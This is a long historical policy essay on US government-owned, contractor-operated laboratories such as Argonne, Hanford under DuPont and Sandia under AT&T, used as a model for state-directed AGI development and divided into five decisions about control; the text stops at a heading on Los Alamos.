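# Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories as a model for state control of AI development

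## How a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory works

In a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory, the state owns the site and equipment and pays an outside organisation to run them with its own staff. The United States has used this arrangement since the Second World War, first for ammunition plants, then for the sites that made the first atomic bombs, and today for nearly all the Department of Energy's national laboratories. This history bears on who would be in control if a government took charge of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as people at nearly all intellectual work, but left the work to private companies.

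Government ownership alone does not determine who controls a laboratory's work. The government may know so little about the work that the operator, the contractor that runs the laboratory, ends up setting its direction. Or the government may supervise so closely that the operator does little more than administrative work. The balance depends on the terms of the contract, how many officials understand the science, and how easily either side could end the arrangement. The contract terms are the easiest to describe because they vary little from one laboratory to the next.

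### Where the arrangement came from

In July 1940 Congress voted emergency money for munitions. The Army's arsenals could supply only about five percent of what a global war seemed likely to need. Arsenals such as Rock Island in Illinois were government-owned and government-operated, with federal employees doing the work. To expand them quickly, the Army would have had to recruit under civil-service rules and teach the recruits to make explosives. The usual alternative was to buy from companies that owned their factories, but few companies had reason to build a cartridge plant that might stand idle after the war.

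During World War II, the War Department paid to build ammunition plants, kept title to the buildings and machinery, and hired experienced manufacturers to staff and run the plants. The companies charged their costs plus a fee, and the government could audit them and renegotiate or end a contract as its needs changed. At the wartime peak, 77 ammunition plants worked this way. One of them, Lake City in Missouri, opened in 1941 and still makes small-arms ammunition. The Army still owns it, and Olin-Winchester now operates it.

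The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, extended the government-owned, contractor-operated model to uranium and plutonium. DuPont ran the reactors at Hanford for a fee of one dollar. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the model the standing arrangement for nuclear weapons work, and the Department of Energy took it over in 1977.

### One year at Argonne

A GOCO laboratory is run under a management and operating contract, which puts an operator in charge of a whole government site for years at a time. The *Management and Operating Contracts* subpart of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, allows only the Department of Energy and other agencies with specific legal authority to sign one, and the head of the agency must authorise it. The work must use facilities that the government owns or controls. (Stanford University operates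 the SLAC accelerator laboratory on land that it owns and leases to the department.) The government and the operator need an unusually close relationship over matters such as safety, security and cost, and the work must be able to continue if the operator changes. It must also stay substantially separate from the operator's other business. A company building AGI for the state would find it hard to keep the two separate, because the project would produce a better version of what the company already sells.

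Argonne National Laboratory, outside Chicago, is a typical case. Its operator is UChicago Argonne, LLC, a company the University of Chicago formed to run it. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers* puts Argonne's spending at $1.25 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, of which the federal government supplied $1.21 billion.

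People begin deciding what Argonne will do in a fiscal year one or two years before it starts on 1 October. The laboratory's scientists propose experiments and machines. The department is the laboratory's sponsor, meaning the agency that owns or pays for it and sets its mission. Department officials choose among the proposals and write a budget request. The White House revises the request, and Congress decides how much money each programme gets. So the sponsor sets the goal, but often by choosing among proposals that the operator's staff helped to write.

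Argonne cannot spend the money in its budget until the department authorises the work. Department officials issue work authorisations, which set out a task, its funding and its dates, and a contracting officer, the official with legal power to commit the government, approves them. An operator that goes beyond its authorisations may have to cover the cost itself. The laboratory has the most discretion over its fund for laboratory-directed research, which Congress caps at a small share of the budget and which the laboratory's director distributes to staff for ideas of their own. Argonne also takes work from other agencies and from companies (businesses paid for $27 million of its research in 2025), but the department has to agree. At Argonne and the other laboratories under the department's Office of Science, officials conduct an in-depth review once such outside work passes a 20 percent threshold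 measured against the operating budget, according to *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a Congressional Research Service study (Gallo, 2026).

The operator, UChicago Argonne, hires the scientists, sets their pay, signs the subcontracts and keeps the buildings running. Its staff are not civil servants, and many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to them. The government originally turned to contractors partly because it had difficulty recruiting scientists under those restrictions. The operator needs the department's consent to replace the laboratory's director, and the department keeps an office of its own employees at each site to supervise daily operations.

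Under cost reimbursement, the government pays all allowable costs, meaning reasonable expenses that fall within the contract and the purchasing rules. These include salaries and electricity but not lobbying or entertainment. In practice, the operator draws on a bank account that the government keeps funded, so it doesn't need to spend its own money. According to long-standing wording in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Research and Development Contracting* (2025), research contracts use cost reimbursement because nobody can confidently estimate costs without precise specifications, which normally rules out a fixed price.

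That reasoning now has to compete with Executive Order 14402 of April 2026, which made fixed-price contracts the federal default and requires agencies to justify in writing any large contract of another type. *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026) exempts research and development contracts from this requirement. Its list of exceptions does not mention management and operating contracts by name, so a site that mainly manufactures things is less clearly exempt than Argonne.

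The operator receives a fee on top of its costs. Argonne's fee is small relative to the laboratory's budget and depends on performance. Before each year begins, the department and the operator set goals for science, management, safety and security. After the year ends on 30 September, officials give a letter grade for each goal, and the grades determine how much of the available fee the operator earns. From 2006 the department offered a much larger performance fee at Los Alamos. This system relies on officials who can tell good research from bad, which is harder the further ahead of everyone else a laboratory is.

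At least once every five years, a contracting officer must review the operating contract and consider whether a change would meaningfully improve performance or cost. Officers often conclude that it would not. The Federal Acquisition Regulation acknowledges that the government often has limited ability to hold a competition or replace a contractor, because the work is unusual and depends on continuity. Battelle, a non-profit research organisation, has run the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory under the same contract since 1964. The University of Chicago has run Argonne, directly or through its company, since the laboratory began. When the department does put a contract out to bid, the bidders compete to provide a fairly thin layer of senior management. If a new contractor wins, most of the staff keep their jobs and change employers, and the government keeps the site and equipment.

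### The rule of what and how

People who defend the GOCO model usually say that the government decides what is to be done and the operator decides how. Gallo traces this version of the original intent to a 2015 commission on the energy laboratories. The government sets the strategic direction and provides the money, and the laboratory works out how to meet the challenge. This division is practical because a customer for research usually cannot specify the method beforehand, and officials who could would have much less need of the laboratory.

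An agency may not use a management and operating contract to let a contractor determine basic government policies, direct federal employees, or exercise police or regulatory powers beyond guarding the plant. But once the head of the agency authorises a contract, the authorisation counts as sufficient proof that the contract respects these limits, and the limits cannot then affect the authorisation's validity. It is therefore largely up to the agency to keep an operator from drifting into making policy.

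The operator's freedom to choose its methods has much weaker legal support. Before signing, contracting officers are supposed to make sure that the government will have "broad and continuing rights to involve itself", if necessary, in technical and managerial decisions, so the operator chooses its methods unless the government overrules it.

People have long disagreed about how far the government should use those rights. In 2013 three think tanks that seldom agree, the conservative Heritage Foundation, the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, jointly complained that the department micromanaged its laboratories. Gallo quotes their objection to the hundreds of site-office employees who approve and double-check decisions that, in the think tanks' view, should belong to research teams and laboratory managers. They wanted the department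 to give laboratories more freedom and to punish those that misused it, if necessary by firing the operator. Government auditors have worried instead about too little oversight. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, put the department's contract management on its list of areas at high risk of fraud, waste and mismanagement in the early 1990s. It narrowed the entry in 2009 to major contracts and projects in environmental cleanup and nuclear security, and in 2025 it still wanted better monitoring of construction delays and cost overruns.

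Both complaints can be true, because an official can approve every purchase order and still miss that a building will open years late. Since 2002 the department has tried to move away from checking individual transactions. Operators now run their own assurance systems, which collect performance data that officials use to oversee the laboratory. Many people involved regard this as an improvement, Gallo reports, but in 2013 the National Academy of Public Administration urged caution because the systems varied in maturity and the department still needed to verify that a given operator's system could find problems before they occurred. A state that oversaw an AI company through the company's own safety data would face much the same difficulty.

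The line between what the sponsor decides and how the operator carries it out depends on how detailed the order is. A sponsor that asks for a study of reactor safety leaves nearly everything to the operator, while one that asks for a reactor of a given design and power by next June leaves only staffing and engineering. The operator can also influence what the sponsor orders. When only the operator's experts know what is feasible, their view of how to do something can determine whether the sponsor asks for it.

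### Federally funded research and development centers

Most of the energy laboratories are also federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), and people often use that term interchangeably with GOCO. GOCO means that the government owns a site and a contractor runs it. An FFRDC is a privately run research body that has a long-term tie to one sponsor, special access to information and limits on competing for other work, but the government does not have to own its buildings.

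The governing text is section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. An agency may sponsor a centre to meet a special long-term need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. A university, another non-profit body or an industrial firm may run the centre, either as an autonomous organisation or as a separate unit of its parent. The centre's staff can see sensitive government data and other suppliers' proprietary data that a normal contractor would not. In return, the centre must operate in the public interest, stay free of conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor, and not use its access to compete with private companies.

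A sponsoring agreement lasts at most five years, and the sponsor may renew it after a review. Among other things, it must state the centre's mission, specify who owns which assets if the relationship ends, and bar the centre from bidding against ordinary firms for federal work, though the parent organisation's other divisions may still bid. The centre may not manufacture in quantity unless Congress authorises it. If the sponsor no longer needs the centre and no other agency takes it on, the sponsor must phase it out. An energy laboratory usually has no separate sponsoring agreement. A standard clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulations System's *Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement* (2024), makes the operating contract serve as one, so the same laboratory is both a GOCO and an FFRDC.

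These rules are being renumbered without changes to their substance. Since 2025, agencies have been adopting a shorter version that moves the FFRDC rules to subpart 35.4. In September 2026 the government proposed making this version permanent but did not set a date for a final rule, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

As of February 2026, 12 agencies sponsored 41 FFRDCs, according to Gallo. The Department of Energy sponsored 16 and the Department of Defense 10. By type, 26 were research and development laboratories, 10 were study and analysis centres, which advise agencies on policy and strategy, and 5 were systems engineering centres, which help agencies specify and test complex systems. FFRDCs performed 5 percent of federally funded research and development in 1953 and 17 percent in 2024.

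Sixteen of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories are both GOCO and FFRDC. The other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, is neither, because the department runs it with its own employees. An FFRDC need not be a GOCO. The non-profit organisations RAND and MITRE operate four and six FFRDCs respectively, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026), but they don't run government-owned plants. They mostly supply analysis and engineering advice from their own offices. The same office's *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, which puts the spending of all 41 centres at $31.8 billion, nevertheless describes them as government-owned and contractor-operated.

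Some GOCO sites are not FFRDCs. Since December 2020, Battelle Savannah River Alliance has run the laboratory at Savannah River in South Carolina, which is an FFRDC. Savannah River Nuclear Solutions runs the surrounding nuclear site, which is not.

| Body | Who owns the site | Who runs it | FFRDC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock Island Arsenal | Army | Army | No |
| Lake City Army Ammunition Plant | Army | Olin-Winchester | No |
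| Argonne National Laboratory | Department of Energy | UChicago Argonne, LLC | Yes |
| Project Air Force | RAND | RAND | Yes |
| A typical commercial arms factory | The company | The company | No |

The FFRDC label could make an AGI centre harder to set up. Every year since 1993, Congress has barred the Department of Defense from creating new FFRDCs, so a military AGI centre would need either a change in that law or room inside an existing FFRDC. Any sponsor of a new FFRDC would also have to show that existing sources could not meet the need effectively, which would be difficult while private companies lead the field.

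### Five decisions

Control of a GOCO laboratory can be divided into five decisions: the goal, the technical route, the pace and stopping point, the use of the product, and the choice of operator. Looking at each separately helps show who actually decided, since the contract establishes only who may. Under the contract, the sponsor makes every decision except the technical route. In a state-directed AGI project, where the government decides whether and when a model is built and receives the result, the five decisions would be whether to build AGI, how to train it, when to slow down or stop, who holds the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), and which company does the work. The history of GOCO sites has an example of each.

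1. Who chose the goal? During the Second World War the War Department wanted small-arms ammunition, and it hired the Federal Cartridge Corporation to make it at the Twin Cities plant in Minnesota.
2. Who chose the technical route? At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the Army paid for competing methods of enriching uranium at the same time. Union Carbide ran a gaseous diffusion plant and Tennessee Eastman an electromagnetic one. The companies had plenty of engineering to work out, but the government had settled which methods to try, so even this decision did not rest wholly with the operators.
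3. Who chose the pace and the stopping point? In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, when tunnelling was already under way. An association of universities was running the project for the Department of Energy, and its physicists wanted to finish.
4. Who chose the use of the product? After 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of the Department of Energy, kept title to all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. A company that made plutonium for the commission had no right to sell it or hold it back.
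5. Who chose the operator? On 1 January 2025 the Fermi Forward Discovery Group replaced the Fermi Research Alliance at Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, after the Department of Energy had put the contract out to bid. The University of Chicago was a partner in both.

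## Companies that ran bomb work for no profit: DuPont at Hanford and AT&T at Sandia

DuPont did not want to make plutonium. In 1942 it was a chemical company with a promising new product in nylon, many government explosives plants to build and run, and no experience of nuclear physics. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, persuaded it to design, build and operate the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State. DuPont asked for a fee of one dollar and protection against nearly every risk it could identify. AT&T, the telephone company, later ran the Sandia weapons laboratory on similar terms but for no fee. Neither company needed the work, so both had unusual power over the conditions.

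### How Groves recruited DuPont

The government told DuPont in stages what the company's work was for. In August and September 1942 DuPont lent chemical engineers to the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab, where scientists were studying how to make plutonium, a new element that looked usable in a bomb. The Army said only that the work had great military importance. On 3 October DuPont agreed to help design a small chemical separation plant, still without knowing its purpose, which officials explained in November. This chronology comes from the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, which the government, the university and DuPont drew up in September 1943 to record how the work had begun and how it might fail.

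Groves wanted DuPont to do the whole job. The company normally designed, built and ran its own plants, while most American chemical firms relied on subcontractors (Johnston 2011, *Making the Invisible Engineer Visible*). One company could therefore take responsibility for the entire works and keep it secret.

DuPont staff spent three days in Chicago and reported grave difficulties but no obvious fatal obstacle. According to Atomic Archive's *Input From DuPont*, the managers thought mass production might be possible by 1945 at best, and they rated the chances as low. They had also learned that other groups were trying to enrich uranium for the same military purpose, and they urged the government to compare the methods before committing itself. The government borrowed three DuPont employees for a five-member review under Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.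 Johnston reports that DuPont's team had more short-term confidence in the University of California's electromagnetic method for enriching uranium. For plutonium, the team preferred a reactor using heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) to one using graphite. Officials asked DuPont to make plutonium anyway, and to use graphite because heavy water was scarce.

DuPont's doubts about its own ability were reasonable, since no industrial firm in the country had worked with nuclear physics. The company also feared an accident. If the cooling water stopped for a few seconds and the safety devices failed, a reactor could burst and spread radioactive smoke over a wide area. It feared for its reputation too, because between 1934 and 1936 a Senate committee had publicised munitions makers' profits from the First World War, and critics had called DuPont a "merchant of death".

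Groves answered by appealing to the government's authority rather than offering money. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the physicist Henry Smyth's official 1945 history of the project, says Groves assured the company that the president, the secretary of war and the Army's chief of staff personally shared his view of the work's importance. The Nuclear Museum's *Corporate Partners* (2014) says it took a call from President Roosevelt to convince DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter. In the Nuclear Museum's *Walter S. Carpenter's Interview*, recorded in 1965, Carpenter mentioned no call and remembered dealing almost entirely with Groves and an associate. He said that the executive committee, about nine people, knew the details, and that the thirty-member board ratified its conclusion without further discussion. DuPont signed a preliminary contract on 21 December 1942, less than three weeks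 after the Met Lab's first chain reaction.

### The terms of the one-dollar contract

DuPont received its costs plus a fixed fee of one dollar. TIME magazine put the cost of the plant at $350 million and reported in 1950 that the government had only just paid the dollar, because the contract had taken so long to close. Carpenter admitted that the fee was "not entirely unselfish". It protected DuPont's reputation, because critics could hardly accuse a company of promoting war for the sake of a dollar. But it also meant that officials could not respond to poor work by withholding part of the fee, as they can at Argonne today. An official who disliked DuPont's work at Hanford could only complain or look for another company.

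DuPont gave up all patent rights as well, so the government would never have to license its own bomb technology from a supplier, and the company could show that it had no commercial stake. The sacrifice was modest. Crawford Greenewalt, the DuPont manager who served as its liaison with the Met Lab, later considered the postwar prospects in his diary. He thought the chance of recovering money spent on atomic energy was "very remote" and expected any patents to expire before anyone could profit from them. By contrast, an AI company that gave up its rights in a model would be giving up its main product.

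The government reimbursed DuPont's direct costs and paid an allowance for head-office expenses, and the company had to return any part of the allowance it did not spend. DuPont supplied its cost estimates before it had finished the designs or even its study of the process, and the parties agreed to put speed, assurance of production and safety ahead of cost. The government therefore carried the whole risk of overruns, so designers could add a margin for error without reducing the company's profit.

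The indemnity, the government's promise to bear DuPont's losses and legal claims, probably mattered most to the company. Carpenter recalled that an accident could have wiped it out. Under the terms in the 1943 memorandum, DuPont would work as safely as its judgment and the advice it received allowed, but the government accepted all responsibility for the results of that judgment and for the acts and omissions of DuPont's employees. Groves's memoir, quoted in the Isegoria blog post *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*, describes a special fund for claims short of a major catastrophe. DuPont controlled the fund so that it would stay available for many years, and the government approved each claim before payment. Groves had in mind the workers who painted watch dials with luminous paint during the First World War and fell ill long afterwards.

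The University of Chicago likewise declined to guarantee that the process would work or that nobody would get hurt. Of the three parties, only the government bore the cost of failure. An operator on these terms loses no money by being careless, so the government relied on DuPont's professional standards and concern for its reputation.

### Who did what

Formally, all three parties had to agree on the design. DuPont recommended the processes and equipment, the university agreed, and the government accepted. Met Lab scientists did the research, answered DuPont's questions and reviewed every major technical decision. DuPont used the results to design, build and run the factory. The government supplied the uranium and chose the site. It rejected Tennessee, where it already owned land, because an accident with a large reactor might have endangered nearby towns.

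The scientists and engineers argued for months about the boundary between their jobs. Greenewalt had no authority over the Chicago scientists and expected to rely on "diplomacy and pleading". But the Met Lab's early plans alarmed him. Its scientists proposed to run a reactor for a month, let its radioactivity decay for a week or two, and then take it apart by remote control, with a circular saw and a crane fitted with suction cups, to get at the uranium. DuPont's engineers wanted a reactor that workers could unload and refuel without dismantling it. Greenewalt concluded privately that "we must infiltrate pile design" (reactors were then called piles).

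With support from Groves and Arthur Compton, the Met Lab's director, Greenewalt moved the planned pilot reactor from the Chicago area to Clinton, Tennessee. The scientists planning it threatened to resign, as did Eugene Wigner, who led the laboratory's theory group and thought his team should guide every stage from design to operation. Johnston attributes much of the friction to the habits of the two institutions rather than to personalities. The Met Lab's physicists were used to improvising, while DuPont's engineers expected to manage projects the company's way.

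DuPont and the Met Lab still benefited from each other's work. The Met Lab first favoured cooling the Hanford reactors with helium, but Wigner's group there worked out a water-cooled design and reported on it in January 1943. DuPont initially accepted helium, then chose water after its own study. According to Smyth, the engineers worried that radioactive gas would leak under high pressure, that large blowers and enough helium would be hard to get, and that uranium would be hard to load and unload. Water also had drawbacks, mainly corrosion and a more complicated reactor.

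DuPont would normally have built a series of larger and larger plants between the laboratory and the factory, but the government set the pace and told it to proceed without the information that engineers would usually require. The pilot reactor at Clinton, X-10, used air cooling rather than Hanford's water cooling, and its planned capacity was 0.4 percent of one Hanford reactor's. DuPont also had to design Hanford before it could learn much from X-10. Smyth wrote that in peacetime no engineer "in his right mind" would have attempted such a scale-up in a single stage.

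### What DuPont's caution was worth at the B Reactor

The first Hanford reactor, the B Reactor, was a block of graphite about 36 feet high and wide, with horizontal aluminium tubes running through it. Workers loaded the tubes with short cylinders of uranium, and pumps forced river water past the cylinders to cool them. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. The graphite slows the neutrons so that other uranium atoms capture them more readily. Some of those atoms then split, and others eventually turn into plutonium.

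Physicists describe the balance with a number, k, the ratio of neutrons in one generation to neutrons in the generation before. The power holds steady when k is exactly 1, and the reaction dies out if k falls below 1. Water, aluminium and other materials that absorb neutrons without splitting lower k. Loading more channels with uranium raises it, partly because a smaller share of the neutrons escapes from a larger mass of uranium and graphite. The designers had very little margin above 1 to work with.

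The physicists calculated that a reactor needed about 1,500 channels, and the design still had that number in September 1943. The three parties already knew the margin was thin. They recorded that losing as few as 15 critically placed tubes might stop a reactor, and that by-products of splitting uranium might "poison" the reaction by absorbing neutrons.

John Wheeler, a Met Lab physicist who worked with DuPont's design group in Wilmington, Delaware, tried to put a limit on that danger. A substance's cross-section, measured in barns, is how readily it captures neutrons. Wheeler calculated that the reactor could tolerate any by-product with a cross-section below about 150,000 barns. The largest that anyone had then measured was about 50,000, so the design looked safe on this point. The DuPont chemist Dale Babcock recalled these figures in the Nuclear Museum's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*.

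Babcock and George Graves, Greenewalt's assistant director, still thought the reactor would likely fall short of its planned 250 megawatts. They proposed putting more uranium in each channel and raising the number of channels to 2,004. By then the shield blocks that the fuel would pass through were ready for shipment, but DuPont decided the delay was acceptable. Some scientists complained that the company was being too cautious, according to Atomic Archive's *Xenon Poisoning*.

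The reactor started up on 26 September 1944 and ran well for a few hours. Then its power fell, and by the next day it had stopped. It recovered without intervention, then failed again. Greenewalt plotted the decline and recognised the pattern of radioactive decay. Wheeler reasoned from the timing that a harmless parent substance was decaying into a daughter that absorbed neutrons. He identified the parent as iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135. Because the xenon forms hours after the uranium splits, the reactor had run normally at first. Once the reactor stopped, the xenon gradually decayed into something harmless and the reaction could resume. Xenon-135 turned out to have a cross-section of about 3.5 million barns, more than twenty times Wheeler's limit.

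Workers solved the problem by loading uranium into the spare channels until the reaction could overcome the poison. They discharged the first irradiated uranium on 25 December 1944, and the first plutonium reached Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the bomb, on 2 February 1945.

The participants disagreed about who deserved the credit. *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (Bankoff, 2004), written by a veteran of the project, credits Hood Worthington, the head of DuPont's design effort, who had followed chemical engineers' normal practice of adding a one-third margin. Wheeler credited Graves in his reminiscences for Web of Stories, and Babcock remembered the proposal as his and Graves's together. All three said it came from within DuPont.

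The margin was barely enough, since Bankoff recalled that the reactor reached steady power with about 1,950 channels loaded, leaving roughly 50 to spare. If his figure is right, a margin of a quarter instead of a third, or 1,875 channels, would have been too small. Luck played a part, because nobody had predicted a poison nearly this strong. But DuPont had left room for mistakes it could not identify in advance. It could do so because it had its own technical staff, authority over the engineering, and a customer that paid for the extra graphite and tubes. A contractor that simply built to the Met Lab's drawings would probably have built 1,500 channels.

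DuPont's independence was also easy for the government to accept, because the company and the Army both wanted a working reactor as soon as possible and differed only about how to get it. The B Reactor case is much weaker evidence about an operator whose technical judgment leads it to want a different outcome from its sponsor.

### General Electric at Hanford and DuPont at Savannah River

DuPont had promised to leave the bomb business after the war, and in 1946 it handed Hanford to General Electric. Carpenter remembered General Electric as "very anxious to take over". The company already made generators and transformers, and it saw the reactor as a product it might one day sell. The reactors it inherited were in poor condition because intense radiation was making the graphite swell and conduct heat less well. Production continued under the new operator because the government owned the plant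 and the plutonium.

In 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked DuPont to build a second plutonium works, at Savannah River in South Carolina. Greenewalt, by then the company's president, told its 122,000 stockholders that DuPont had not wanted the job and had accepted only on assurances from the highest levels of government. The company again received its costs and a one-dollar fee, with no patents. (AIP's archive description, *E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Company Atomic Energy Division records*, gives the fee as a dollar a year.) Meanwhile, the government was pursuing three antitrust suits to break DuPont up. TIME quoted the *New York Times* columnist Arthur Krock, who complained that officials were trying to make the company bigger and smaller at the same time.

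DuPont had more authority at Savannah River than at Hanford. It took responsibility for the whole project, including the design work that depended on nuclear science, and it chose heavy water, which its engineers had preferred in 1942. It still relied on the government's laboratories for physics, but it questioned them more than it had at Hanford. In January 1951 Charles Wende, a DuPont engineer, pressed scientists at Argonne, the Met Lab's successor, to investigate a small unexplained effect in one of their reactors. He reminded them that nobody had analysed a small effect in the X-10 pilot reactor, and that the same effect on a larger scale had nearly ruined Hanford. DuPont ran Savannah River until 1989, when Westinghouse took over.

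A company that works for a one-dollar fee is hard to push into work that doesn't interest it. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission asked DuPont to design heavy-water reactors for generating electricity and to have one running by 1962. DuPont's engineers moved slowly. The commission reduced its request to open-ended studies, which also came to nothing.

### AT&T at Sandia

Sandia began as the part of Los Alamos that assembled bombs and made some of their components, on a military base outside Albuquerque, New Mexico. The University of California, which ran Los Alamos, had never been happy about managing Sandia, and in 1948 it asked the Atomic Energy Commission to release it from the job, arguing that an academic institution should not do ordnance work in peacetime. The commission wanted an operator with factory experience to turn the early bombs into weapons that soldiers could use in the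 field.

The Atomic Energy Commission chose AT&T to run Sandia after taking advice from Mervin Kelly, the executive vice-president of AT&T's Bell Telephone Laboratories. According to *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman, 1988), a history published by Sandia, Commission officials drafted several letters for President Truman, who picked one and sent it on 13 May 1949, offering AT&T the chance "to render an exceptional service in the national interest".

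AT&T had a particular reason to be careful, because in January the Justice Department had sued to separate it from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm. The commission wanted the combined company to run Sandia. AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, asked for assurance that the government would not use the Sandia contract against the company in court. He also wanted the record to show that AT&T had not sought the work. Justice Department officials told the commission that they saw no antitrust obstacle. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, then spoke to Truman. Wilson wrote afterwards that Lilienthal had hinted that the department had no plan to press the suit.

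The government did pursue the case after a delay, and in 1956 AT&T accepted a settlement that imposed strict regulation but let it keep Western Electric. Furman gives weight to AT&T's tradition of public service and doubts that the company gained much beyond goodwill. Wilson's note is evidence that he hoped for more. An operator that takes no fee may still want something else from the government, and a contract that covers only money will not show it.

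AT&T refused a fee for much the same reason as DuPont. General James McCormack, who directed the commission's military applications work, wanted to pay one so that the commission could criticise the operation and make AT&T pay for blunders. Fred Lack, a Western Electric vice-president, argued that in exchange for taking no fee, the company should have freedom to operate and a contract that required "good industrial practice" instead of detailed cost rules. The commission agreed. A later version of the contract made Western Electric's own practices the standard. Together, these terms removed the financial penalty and much of the commission's basis for judging the work.

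Western Electric set up a subsidiary, Sandia Corporation, with $1,000 of capital, which it invested in government savings bonds. When Sandia Corporation took charge on 1 November 1949, 14 of the laboratory's 1,742 employees came from the Bell System, AT&T's group of companies. AT&T did not profit from selling equipment to the laboratory, apart from communications equipment, until a new contract lifted the restriction in 1983. The government granted AT&T a non-exclusive licence to use government-owned patents from Sandia.

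### Secrecy and the Green Run

Secrecy hampered the work at Hanford from the beginning. Engineers and supervisors knew what they had to do but not why, and construction workers and operators knew nothing of the plant's purpose. The three parties to the 1943 memorandum agreed that secrecy had harmed speed, quality and assurance of performance. It also kept workers and neighbours from judging the risks for themselves. Carpenter recalled that some 50,000 people were on or near the site when operations started, and that DuPont had organised cars to evacuate them if a reactor ran out of control.

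Concealment continued after the war. On the night of 2 to 3 December 1949, while General Electric was running the site, Hanford deliberately released a large quantity of radioactive gas. American officials wanted to monitor Soviet plutonium production from the air and needed a known source to test their instruments. The Air Force had sampled the air over Hanford and Oak Ridge from aircraft but had detected the plants only at close range. The release became known as the Green Run because staff dissolved "green" uranium fuel, which had cooled for much less than the usual 90 to 100 days and so held more radioactive iodine.

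The test caused the largest single release of iodine-131 in Hanford's history, according to the National Park Service's *The Green Run*, and contaminated vegetation from Kettle Falls in northern Washington to Klamath Falls in southern Oregon. Iodine-131 tends to collect in the thyroid gland. In *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), Congress's auditors at GAO judged that the test was not unsafe at the time, but the release had exceeded Hanford's own limits for contamination of plants and animal tissue. GAO also counted 12 other planned releases at three nuclear sites between 1948 and 1952. The Green Run stayed classified until 1986, according to the presidential Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE).

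The government ordered the Green Run. The committee's charter, as reproduced in DOE's *Roadmap to the Project*, attributes the test to the Atomic Energy Commission and the Air Force, and IFLScience's *The Green Run* says representatives of both planned it at a meeting at Hanford on 25 October 1949. General Electric's employees presumably carried it out. The individuals who approved it were harder to identify. After one release of documents, WISE International, an anti-nuclear newsletter, quoted Jim Thomas, a campaign group's research director, as saying that nobody outside yet knew who had authorised the test. The newsletter also reported an earlier experiment, in December 1944, when DuPont was the operator. Carl Gamertsfelder, a radiation control manager at Hanford, said the fuel had cooled for about half the normal time. The detailed records had been lost or destroyed.

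Part of the motive for secrecy was financial. Mark Goodman, who studied the deliberate releases for the advisory committee, found that the Atomic Energy Commission gave its insurance branch a formal role in deciding what to declassify, to protect the commission and its officials from legal liability. Indemnity had made this more likely. An operator that must pay for the harm it does has a reason to hide it. When the government promises to pay instead, it takes on that reason, and it can also classify the evidence.

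### Indemnity after the war

In 1949 AT&T wanted the same promise DuPont had obtained in wartime, that the government would cover the cost of accidents. Its lawyers argued that a contractor making atomic weapons acted as an instrument of the government and should not bear that cost. Western Electric's general counsel also worried that the promise might be limited to money Congress had already set aside, which could be far too little after a disaster.

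The commission took the question to Lindsay Warren, the comptroller general, who ruled on whether federal spending was lawful. Warren did not object to the clause, under which the government would cover claims for injury and damage even if the contractor or its employees had been negligent. The contract's $10 million spending limit would not apply to these claims, although Congress might have to vote more money. One precedent for this peacetime ruling was an April 1943 decision that had allowed a similar promise in a secret war contract.

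The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 wrote indemnity into law and extended it to private nuclear power, which companies were reluctant to enter without protection. Owners of large reactors had to buy the private insurance then available, about $60 million, and the government promised up to $500 million more for each accident. The Act also authorised the Atomic Energy Commission to indemnify its own contractors up to $500 million. Congress capped total liability as well. Under DuPont's arrangement, the government had taken on the company's risk of a catastrophe, whereas the cap left victims to bear any losses above it unless Congress chose to help them.

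### The five decisions at Hanford

The government chose the goal, though DuPont got it to compare plutonium with the rival methods first. DuPont employees made up most of the review committee, but the review did not free the company from the assignment.

DuPont had its greatest influence over the technical route. Its choices needed the university's agreement and the government's acceptance, and officials ruled out heavy water because there was not enough of it. Within those limits, DuPont chose water cooling and added the channels that saved the B Reactor.

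The government set the pace and scale. It had told DuPont that the bomb would need about 15 to 18 kilograms of plutonium. DuPont then calculated how soon one, two, three or four reactors could produce successive amounts of that size, and on that basis the Army's contracting officer ordered three reactors instead of the four originally planned. DuPont could withdraw from the work, as it did in 1946, but it had no power to shut down the reactors.

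DuPont had no part in deciding how the plutonium would be used. Its duty ended when it delivered the plutonium to the government at the plant, and it declared in writing that it had no opinion on whether plutonium would work as a weapon. The decision to use the bomb was President Truman's. The Interim Committee, a group of senior officials and scientists, advised him through the secretary of war.

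Groves chose DuPont to run Hanford, but the company could credibly have refused because it made its money from nylon, paint and explosives. It used that leverage to protect itself from blame, lawsuits and financial loss, and to secure full control of the engineering. It did not ask for any control over the plutonium.

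## The University of California and Los Alamos, 1943 to 1945

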